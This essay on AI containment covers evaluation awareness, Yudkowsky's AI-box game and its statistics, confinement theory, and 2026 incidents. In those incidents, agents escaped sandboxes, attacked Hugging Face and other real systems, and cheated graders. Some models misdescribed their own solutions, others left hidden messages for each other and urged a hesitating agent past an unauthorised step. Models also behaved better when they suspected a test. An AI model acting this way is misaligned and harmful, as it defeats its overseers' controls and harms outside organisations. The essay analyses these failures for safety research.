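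peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. The experiment also told the model about the test, so it doesn't show what the model does about tests it detects by itself. The added line may have worked partly as a hint, since a statement that somebody is measuring behaviour also suggests that behaviour matters. And less cheating did not always mean more honesty. In some runs that had at first looked like grading errors, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solution.

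If an effect of this size were common, it would distort what evaluators see. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and recognises 80% of tests. The evaluators would measure

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

If the model never mistook ordinary use for a test, it would cheat 34% of the time in use. The 80% is invented, and the other two figures come from one task. A better detector would make the model look safer without changing how it behaved in use.

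Stronger evidence comes from experiments that remove a model's awareness of being tested instead of adding it. Baek and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research got a similar result when they removed awareness of the test from models' written reasoning. Nobody had told those models they were being tested, so some of their good behaviour seems to have depended on detecting the test themselves.

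It is hard to tell how much of any particular improvement in a model's behaviour comes from its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

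### Performing for researchers

The human writing that language models are trained on includes many stories in which an AI realises it is in a test, and a good deal of research about AI systems that misbehave in tests. A model might therefore write "this looks like a test", or even misbehave, because that is what AI characters do in that situation.

Researchers have found that some models behave better when they believe they are being monitored, and often interpret this as scheming, meaning the model deliberately hides its real goals. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be giving safety researchers the behaviour they seem to be looking for, much as the flattering programs in the previous section gave users what they approved of.

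Baek and colleagues mainly argue that a scheming model should behave well whenever it suspects a test. Models that have been told they are deployed still suspect a test fairly often, and misbehave anyway. This suggests that they aren't scheming, but doesn't prove it. If a model suspects a test 15–55% of the time, it accepts the claim of deployment the other 45–85% of the time, and most of its misbehavior could happen then. Baek and colleagues also note that a sophisticated schemer might not trust the cues it had noticed.

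The researchers also examined internal features of gpt-oss-20b while it processed recorded responses from an earlier study, in which a model had believed its conversations were either monitored or private. Features related to ratings were active in 13.7% of samples in the monitored condition and 8.6% in the private one, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. For features related to getting caught, the difference was only 1.8 points. This fits a concern with scores better than a fear of discovery, but the 5.1-point difference is hardly larger than its standard error, which is about 4.8 points if the two conditions are independent. Amplifying either kind of feature made the model more sensitive to signs of a test by a similar amount, so that experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

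The result was clearer when Baek and colleagues trained four models to agree with users more. All four became better at telling the researcher's style from the ordinary one, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. The models' scores on tests of misalignment rose by less than five points. A model that has learned to please people may therefore pay closer attention to who they are. Baek and colleagues say their results do not rule out scheming.

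Whether a model believes it is being tested or is only role-playing that belief may matter less to an operator than it seems. If the model behaves as its character would, its behavior still depends on signs of a test. The possibility of role-play is a good reason to doubt what a model says about itself, but a weaker reason to doubt experiments that change those signs and measure what the model does.

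### Tests that look artificial

Another objection is that the tests themselves produce the behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the researchers usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared.

Such modifications can create a false result. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. It would probably have declined after almost any change, because the researcher had tuned the other details to work with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and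 randomly chosen models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would help the model achieve something. Examples were a threat to replace it, a conflict between its goals and people's, and a suggestion that a human would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. They measured each effect as a change in odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%.

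Strategic features explained the models' behaviour about as well as non-strategic ones, such as instructions about style of reasoning or independence. This suggests that the misbehaviour was partly calculated and partly a reaction to odd or leading prompts. More capable models were not more strategic overall, but they tended to react more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's.

In these scenarios, the four features that most affected the model's behaviour were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, an instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and an instruction about how independently to act. The suggestion that a human would review the model's actions had less effect.

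## Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment in 2002 for people who said they would simply refuse to release an AI. In this role-playing game, one person plays the AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The person playing the AI already knows that a human is reading the messages, but a language model in a box would have to work out whether anyone was.

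### The claim and the rules

Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), which announced the game, extends the dialogue about sealed hardware described earlier. The doubter says no argument could change their mind, even one from a transhuman AI (an AI more capable than any human). The other speaker proposes a test in which the two talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The doubter may resolve beforehand to believe whatever they like. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the doubter gets $10.

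Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that many people planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. He thought that such an AI could take over the minds of the people around it, however good the rest of the security. They answered that they couldn't imagine any words that would persuade them against their will, and he wanted a win in the game to prove them wrong. The game tests a belief about human resistance to persuasion, so a human persuader can carry out the test without any AI.

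Yudkowsky wrote up the suggested rules after playing twice. The ones that matter most appear in a later player's summary, by Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*:

- The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the full two hours. The AI can't lose before then, and the game may continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats.
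- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A release obtained by a trick doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being irrational or dropping out of character.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

Under the protocol, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends a message saying so. Yudkowsky cited this rule in reply to a critic who worried that the AI player might cheat, since no cheating could produce a win without the gatekeeper's consent.

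The secrecy rule has drawn the most complaints. In another reply on the mailing list, Yudkowsky said that people who read a transcript would decide that it wouldn't have convinced them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This is a fair point, because the AI player might have said something quite different to someone else. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the game from judging why the gatekeeper gave in.

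### The record

Nathan Russell played the first gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10. The Manitoban's *The Singularity* (2014) describes him as a computer science student who had publicly doubted that an AI could talk its way out. He released the AI. David McFadzean played for $20 in July. He couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to make him release it, but he released it too.

People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. Carl Shulman released the AI, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

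The best-documented later games are those of a player called Tuxedage, who lost a first attempt as the AI in January 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. By then Tuxedage had tightened the rules, so that gatekeepers had to read and consider what the AI wrote and could not do anything else during the game.

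In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports losing two games as the AI. In each, the gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if the AI had won. One game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, and the other lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words. Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, but this includes games played as the gatekeeper. The posts describe only one win in four games as the AI.

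| AI player | Gatekeeper | Result | Public support for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released | Mailing-list posts |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released | Mailing-list posts |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Released | Both players' word |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Not released | Yudkowsky's admission that he lost |
| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Not released | Yudkowsky's admission that he lost |
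| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released | Both players' word, and a third person who read the log |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Not released | Both players' word |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not released | Both players' word, and Alexei, who read the log |
| Ra | Datawitch | Released | Datawitch's account |

Other reports are weaker still. A participant in Byzantine Laser's forum thread, *The AI Box Experiment*, mentions a sequel with a different AI player. This may be the series that one of Tuxedage's readers recalled, in which every gatekeeper gave in except a fundamentalist Christian who refused to discuss the matter. The reader called this memory "extremely fallible" and said the player might have made it all up.

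Someone reading a log can confirm that the conversation took place and that both sides followed the rules, but the log is less useful for judging how much the gatekeeper wanted to win.

An unknown number of games also went unreported. One of Datawitch's readers had won as gatekeeper, never reported it because the result seemed predictable, and wondered how many others had done the same. Suppose people play 100 games and the AI wins two. If players report every release but only one refusal in 20, readers will hear of two releases and about five refusals, and may conclude that the AI wins nearly 30% of the time.

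### What the AI player knows before the first message

The program in the running example sends its messages to three sources, only one of which could release it. In the game, every message goes to a single source, a human who can open the box, has read the rules and has agreed to keep answering. The AI player knows all this in advance, so the game can't show whether a boxed system would represent its operator separately from its hardware, or could learn to.

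The players also share a language, a culture and usually an interest in AI. Some know each other well. Tuxedage had met Alexei before their game, and Ra and Datawitch live together. Even then, the AI player can misjudge the gatekeeper. Tuxedage blamed the loss to Alexei mainly on misreading Alexei's personality. A human with years of experience of other people can make that mistake about an acquaintance, so a system with only a few thousand typed replies to go on would presumably make it more often.

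The person playing the AI also knows what release means. They know that there is an outside, that the gatekeeper controls access to it, and which phrase ends the game. The boxed program would have to work all of this out from its record of messages and scores, which might contain no example of anything like a release.

The rules even let the AI player claim achievements without producing them. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real, whereas a real AI would have to produce it. Alexei thought it was a loophole that the AI player could decide facts about the imaginary world, and got Tuxedage to agree that the gatekeeper would decide them instead. Alexei believed afterwards that the AI player would have won under the original rule.

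Colin Hales raised the underlying objection on the mailing list in July 2002. He wrote that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He added that people would still propose larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI with exposure to the outside and box it afterwards. He said a clear demonstration that humans can't keep an AI in would make all of this moot.

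But this reply works only for an AI that starts with the knowledge of the person playing the AI. In 2002, an AI trained on the outside world and then boxed was one hypothetical among several. A language model now fits that description. It starts with most of what the game gives the AI player, but it can't be certain that a person with the power to release it is reading. A program that has never seen a human sentence might never reach the stage at which the game starts.

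The game also defines escape narrowly. In one later game, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucrat, referring every request to somebody else. Within the story, the AI had gained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones. It had also designed microscopic robots, which the gatekeeper's side had checked and released into the atmosphere. This still counted as a win for the gatekeeper because nobody had agreed to let the AI out. Counting releases can therefore miss cases in which the AI got most of what a release would have given it.

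### One success is enough, if it is a success

The usual reply to complaints about the small number of games is that a single win by the AI player is enough to refute a universal claim such as "nobody could persuade me" or "no determined person would give in". Datawitch makes this argument and lists the handicaps the AI player overcame: the gatekeeper has to hold out for a few hours rather than a working lifetime, the AI can't get out by any technical route, and the AI player isn't superintelligent. If a human can win despite these handicaps, a far more capable AI should find it easier.

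The argument is right about the asymmetry between wins and losses, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose someone gives even odds to the view that a good talker can win over a determined gatekeeper. If the view is true, a skilled player gets a release in 30% of games. If it is false, a release happens only when the gatekeeper was not really determined, or was pretending, and that occurs in 1% of games. After one reported release, the probability that the view is true is

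(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 97%

After one reported refusal instead, it is

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 41%

One release changes the answer far more than one refusal does, but the size of the change depends almost entirely on the 1%. If gatekeepers who were not determined, or who pretended, account for releases in 10% of games, the first figure falls to 75%. If they account for releases in 30%, a release is no evidence. Readers cannot estimate this number because of the secrecy rule, so the unpublished transcripts weaken the argument more than the small number of games does.

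The simpler worry is that a gatekeeper might only pretend to be persuaded. Readers have suspected since the early games that a gatekeeper might report a release to make people take the risk from AI seriously. An AI player could urge the gatekeeper to do this, but the argument would work only because the release isn't real, and people disagree about whether the rules allow it. Yudkowsky has said he used no bribes and no clever trick. Shulman argued that the defeats count against collusion, since a player who had arranged his wins would not have accepted two expensive games and lost them. One reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted person could read each log and publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. That would keep the conversation private and remove much of the doubt.

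Generalizing from a human player to a superhuman AI also depends on the unstated assumption that the AI knows at least as much about people as the human player did. Given that knowledge, more ability makes persuasion easier. Yudkowsky's wins are not evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it if it can prove hard theorems but has no hypothesis about what is answering it.

### How determined were the gatekeepers?

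Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the first two results but asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for refusing, so that readers could see how firm the commitment was before it failed. In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, suggested using a story to give gatekeepers a stronger motive and replacing the single gatekeeper with a committee. He suspected that a group of role-players might be too easy to beat, since his own group had just accepted an offer from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

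Shulman's account of the third game supports Finney's doubt. He went in intending not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thinks Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful reason outside the game to hold out. Although Shulman released the AI, he continued to support using boxes where they make sense.

Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games, but this is only weak evidence that the stakes mattered. If they made no difference and his two losses had fallen at random among the five games, both would have been in high-stakes games three times in ten. The losses also came in his last two games, so tiredness or harder opponents could explain them equally well.

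Real stakes would also differ from a bet in that raising them would not always make a gatekeeper more stubborn. Within the story, a gatekeeper may decide that releasing the AI is the best thing to do, and without a bet they have no incentive to refuse. A real gatekeeper would have much more to fear from a mistake, but also more to gain if the AI could offer something valuable, such as a real cure.

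The gatekeepers had also selected themselves. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, points out that the first gatekeeper had thought a release unlikely and the second had thought it impossible. Yudkowsky needed such people, because persuading someone who already expected to lose would not have refuted anyone. But they also found the question interesting enough to spend two hours on it with a stranger. Yudkowsky expected to do worse against people who hadn't asked to play, because they would lack the background to act out the conversation and be less willing to part with their money.

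Players' own estimates don't settle the matter. Before the two games that Tuxedage lost as the AI, Alexei put the AI's chance of winning at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper put it below 1%, while Tuxedage put it at 90% and 85%. If Tuxedage's figures had been right, the probability of losing both games would have been 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. Yet both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and thought that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80–90% of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether they said this partly to justify the money they had spent.

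Five games are enough to reject the most confident version of the doubters' claim, at least for players like these. If each of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had a 1% chance of giving in, he would win three or more of the five games about once in 100,000 attempts. Beyond that, the true rate is almost unknown. With three wins in five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 15% to 95%. Even that assumes Yudkowsky fixed the number of games in advance, but he stopped after losing.

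### Prison guards and other gatekeepers

One of Datawitch's readers objected that prisoners and guards play something like this game a million times a day, and the prisoners almost always lose. Another reader, who works in a hospital system, replied that escapes are less rare than that, recalling two alerts about prisoners who had escaped their escorts during treatment. But running from an escort is not persuasion, so these cases don't refute the comparison.

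The guards are better evidence than the game in some ways, because there are far more of them, they didn't volunteer for a contest in persuasion, and they face real penalties. But few prisoners spend two hours trying to talk a guard into opening the door, and no guard has to listen if they do. So although prisons suggest that ordinary people under ordinary rules rarely give in to other people, the game suggests that someone who must keep listening to a skilled and prepared talker sometimes will.

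Real guards also rarely decide alone, but Yudkowsky's gatekeepers always did. SoundLogic's case shows why this matters. After thinking it over, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out. In the comments on Tuxedage's report, SoundLogic described the willingness to do so as something like a phase, longer than a momentary lapse but not permanent. Such a phase would be enough to free a real AI if one person could open the box at once, but not if the release took effect a week later and needed that person's renewed consent.

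A committee would help in a similar way, but how much would depend on how its members differ. If each of three gatekeepers independently had a 20% chance of giving in, all three would give in 0.8% of the time. If they read the same conversation and reacted the same way, the figure would stay close to 20%.

Someone who thinks that persuasion is rare may still not be reassured. One reader of the early reports argued that a 1% chance of talking a gatekeeper round puts a limit on security that no other precaution can remove. Over 100 independent conversations, that chance adds up to

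1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Shulman replied that other precautions can make the AI less likely to try, for example if it expects to lose something by failing. This assumes the AI weighs the consequences of failure, which a system shaped only by selection might not do.

Several readers of Datawitch's account thought the scenario was out of date, because companies now connect their AI systems to the internet soon after building them. One of them replied that people at those companies still read a model's output before approving its release. These people are gatekeepers in the sense used here, and they may be just as sure as Russell and McFadzean were that nothing they read could mislead them.

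### What a controlled measurement would need

Han and colleagues' test at Meta measured, under controlled conditions, an AI's influence on people who had not signed up for a contest. Training made the chatbot earn more hearts from users. But users lost nothing by giving a heart, and none had resolved never to give one, so the test doesn't measure how often a system can overcome a firm refusal.

To measure that, an experimenter would have to recruit gatekeepers with no interest in the outcome, pay them a substantial sum for refusing, and randomly assign them to a persuader or to a partner who only made conversation. The second group is needed because some people will release an AI out of boredom or curiosity, and those releases should not be attributed to the persuader.

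Showing that persuasion is rare would take many more games than showing that it is possible. If persuasion succeeded in 1% of games, a set of 100 games would still have a 37% chance of producing no releases. An experimenter would need 299 games with no release to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. At two hours per game, that is about 600 hours of conversation. Even then, the result would apply only to persuaders no better than those in the experiment.

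In Yudkowsky's game, the human playing the AI knows from the start that they are talking to a gatekeeper who can release them. An experiment that was also about boxed AI systems would have to remove this advantage. The experimenter could put an error handler and an automatic grader on the same channel as the gatekeeper, remove the labels, and not tell the system that release was possible. The experiment would then also measure in how many games the system addressed the gatekeeper, which Yudkowsky's game assumes happens every time.

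## Whether containment can hold

Research on confining programs is older than research on dangerous AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could store the data where the owner will later look, or hide it in expected output, such as the bill. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, a side effect not meant to carry information, such as the load it puts on the computer.

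Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid the program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, and instead required every program it calls to be either trusted or confined. A leak of this kind also needs a willing receiver. The owner in Lampson's problem knows to look for a signal, but a boxed AI usually has no accomplice outside, so a covert signal achieves nothing unless something outside responds to it.

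Later writers replaced the dishonest program with a mind more capable than its keepers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house and having only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge expected the prisoner to come up with helpful-looking advice that would also set them free. His prisoner knows from the start that the masters exist and want advice.

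In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a "leakproof" virtual world, meaning one that no information gets out of. He concluded that this would be impossible or pointless, since even watching the virtual world lets information out. He also wanted to limit what information gets in, because a system that learned enough about human psychology might persuade people to let it out.

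Two papers from 2012 looked for a compromise. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, restated Lampson's problem for AI as how to stop the system from exchanging information with the outside through any channel, intended or covert, without authorisation from the people in charge. He suggested asking only "safe questions", for which people could list every possible answer and evaluate each one without the AI's help.

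### Why a useful box leaks

These works share an argument with three premises:

1. A box is useful only if information comes out of it.
2. People act on that information.
3. What people do affects the world outside.

It follows that a useful boxed system affects the world. The premises are hard to dispute, but they are also true of a weather forecast, so they don't show that the effects go against the makers' wishes. Someone who expects boxes to fail has to show this, which requires a further premise: that planning or selection will favour outputs with effects that people don't want and don't notice in time. Vinge supports this premise with the difference in thinking speed between the AI and people, and Yudkowsky with his AI-box game. Boxed Myopic AI is consistent with all three numbered premises, and is meant to remove the AI's motive for causing such effects.

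The size of the channel limits how finely a system can steer what people do. If it gives k answers of b bits each, and people respond to each set of answers in a fixed way, it can choose among at most

2^(k × b)

outcomes. One yes-or-no answer allows two, and the operator can think through both beforehand. Twenty such answers allow about a million. A text of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 30 symbols, allows about 10^1477.

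A narrow channel protects people from a system that needs them to carry out a complicated plan, but it also limits what they can gain. With 20 yes-or-no answers, the system could pick the best of a million drugs that chemists had already listed, but it couldn't describe a new one. The chemists also couldn't evaluate a million answers in advance, so the question would no longer be safe in Yampolskiy's sense. A narrow channel doesn't help if one of the permitted answers is dangerous in itself. For example, if people ask whether to start a reactor that has a hidden fault, a one-bit answer is enough to cause a disaster.

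The argument also leaves out failures that don't involve a reader. If the system can reach an outside computer directly, it can affect the world even if nobody reads its answers.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that the limits of computation make strict containment impossible. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

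Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has a perfect harm checker. For any program R and input D, Harm(R, D) is true if running R on D would harm people, and false otherwise. They construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T with its input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the world.
2. If T stops, it carries out some act that harms people.

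HaltHarm reaches the harmful act only if T stops, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I

The harm checker could therefore also predict perfectly whether any program stops. Turing showed that no such predictor exists, so no perfect harm checker exists either.

This result covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could run any other program, could receive any input that program might receive, and could do at least one harmful thing. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Since such a strategy needs the harm checker, they conclude that containment is incomputable.

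Very little of this depends on intelligence, since an ordinary programming language on a computer that controls a power station would satisfy the same assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle this.

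### Proofs about one program, or about the box

The main reply is that the theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but designers need a proof for only one design. The paper's own example, the "busy beaver", is a very simple idealised computer that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can, and then stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but a proof can still settle a particular size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the longest-running machine with five working states known to stop ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The computer-checked proof covers about 17 trillion possible machines.

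Finite memory offers another way around the theorem in principle. A sealed computer with no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so running it for long enough would show which. This isn't practical, because a single gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, and the computer could pass through far too many of them before it stopped or repeated one.

A control strategy can also be safe without being perfect. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the strategy must allow everything harmless. If designers drop that requirement, they can block every program they can't prove harmless. No harmful program then gets through, if their proofs and definition of harm are correct. The theorem implies that they will also block some harmless programs, which makes the box less useful.

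Some guarantees don't require predicting what the program will do. In the running example, the error handler counts the characters in each message and rejects any message over the length limit, so the limit holds whatever program is inside. This works even though nobody could write a method that determines, for every possible program, whether it will ever send a message that long. The handler only has to detect a violation from the message itself. It couldn't enforce "harms nobody" this way, since a short and polite message might persuade the operator to do something disastrous.

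Designers can therefore hope to prove much more about the machinery than about the people. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) gives a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, the part that keeps programs apart, follows its specification. Nobody has a comparable specification of a human operator. The seL4 proof still assumes that the hardware works as described, and this assumption can fail. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, depended on physical effects that don't appear in a circuit diagram.

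Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, and they think restricting it this way would prevent it from helping with epidemics or climate change. This is a serious objection to verifying the AI itself, but it rests on a judgement about which designs would be useful rather than on the theorem. It has less force against verifying the box, which can be much simpler than the program inside it.

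### Escaping from a simulation

Yampolskiy later connected containment to the idea that people live in a simulation. In *How to Hack the Simulation?* (2022), he argued that if no virtual environment can hold a sufficiently capable AI for long, then simulated people should be able to escape from theirs, at least with the help of such an AI. Conversely, if escape from a simulation is impossible, containing an AI should be possible.

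The inference works only if the claim about AI covers every virtual environment, whoever built it. A single inescapable simulation would refute that claim, but human engineers would still not know how to build one, and its builders might be far more capable than they are. Nobody knows whether people live in a simulation, so the fact that nobody has left one is not evidence that boxes work.

An oracle and simulated people also differ in how they could escape. An oracle could try to persuade its operators, who want its answers. Simulated people might have nobody watching them, or judges who watch but never reply, as in Cannell's simulated worlds. If nobody is watching, they have no one to persuade and could escape only through a flaw in the machinery.

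### Two ways out

A box can fail through people, when something the AI communicates leads an operator to extend its reach, for example by releasing it or by running code whose purpose the operator has misunderstood. It can also fail through machinery, when the AI's own actions reach something the box should have sealed off.

| | Through people | Through machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must represent | How the operator will respond, if it plans the persuasion; nothing about the operator, if training has reinforced a habit that works | How the computers around it respond to its actions |
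| Safeguards | Few permitted answers, several gatekeepers, a delay before any release, changes of operator | No outside connection, few shared services, monitoring, automatic shutdown |
| Whether ignorance of operators helps | Yes against planned persuasion; not against reinforced habits | Very little |

The program in the running example could learn a lot about its machinery without inferring that people exist. Each "invalid input" response is evidence about the error handler. If the handler had a flaw, the program could find it by trying messages and predicting the results, using a world model that contained only devices. Training a system only on mathematics and code, to keep it from learning about people, would make it worse at persuasion but leave it well prepared to find faults in software.

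Ignorance could make this kind of failure worse, because a system that can't tell a company's computer from test equipment has no reason to leave the computer alone.

People can also contribute to a containment failure through hardware without the AI influencing them. For example, a technician might open the box by forgetting to disconnect a cable. Someone has to check the cable to prevent this, because being better at resisting persuasion would not help.

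### The escapes of July 2026

In 2026 the laboratories reported their own containment failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was responsible for most of this.

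The escape was through computer systems, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone being persuaded to release a model. But people did miss warnings. One internal team had seen unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how far the messages went.

The models were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed that OpenAI's automatic grader would also check how they had found it. The grader made no such check. The agents' model of its code was detailed but wrong, and the extra attacks harmed Hugging Face without improving the agents' scores.

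OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, and then shared discoveries and divided up the work. They were also willing receivers in Lampson's sense. When one agent hesitated because its next step would be unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This resembles the persuasion that Yudkowsky feared, except that both sides were AI systems. OpenAI reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. A box with many agents therefore has a weakness that doesn't depend on human operators.

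### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic's later assessment, mentioned earlier, covers four incidents.

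Containment failed through the machinery here too, but the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic says that none of them deliberately tried to escape, and that they attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise.

The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's system in all four of its runs and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a piece of harmful software would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. It published the software, and 15 real systems ran it. Some of these were automated security scanners, which the model took for scripted characters in the test. An internal research model broke into one company's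 system but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence could tell the real world from a simulation because the real one is larger and makes more sense. These models were far from superintelligent, and their instructions contained false information, so their mistakes don't refute that claim. The mistakes show that a system can reach the real world without knowing it, and that a false belief about being in a box can be dangerous. The research model had a reason to stop only after it dropped that belief. Anthropic cautions that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison of models.

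OpenAI separately reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It had also strengthened its sandboxes so that breaking into one part would not by itself give a model internet access. A new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the activity.

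A month later, another model got out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that on 20 September an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI said that the incident had exposed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The agent had again got out through machinery, and the chatbot it contacted was also a machine. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more.

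OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes since then. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

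OpenAI uses its strongest models to search for remaining weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The engineers had overlooked each of these flaws, and a test that finds several can't show that none are left.

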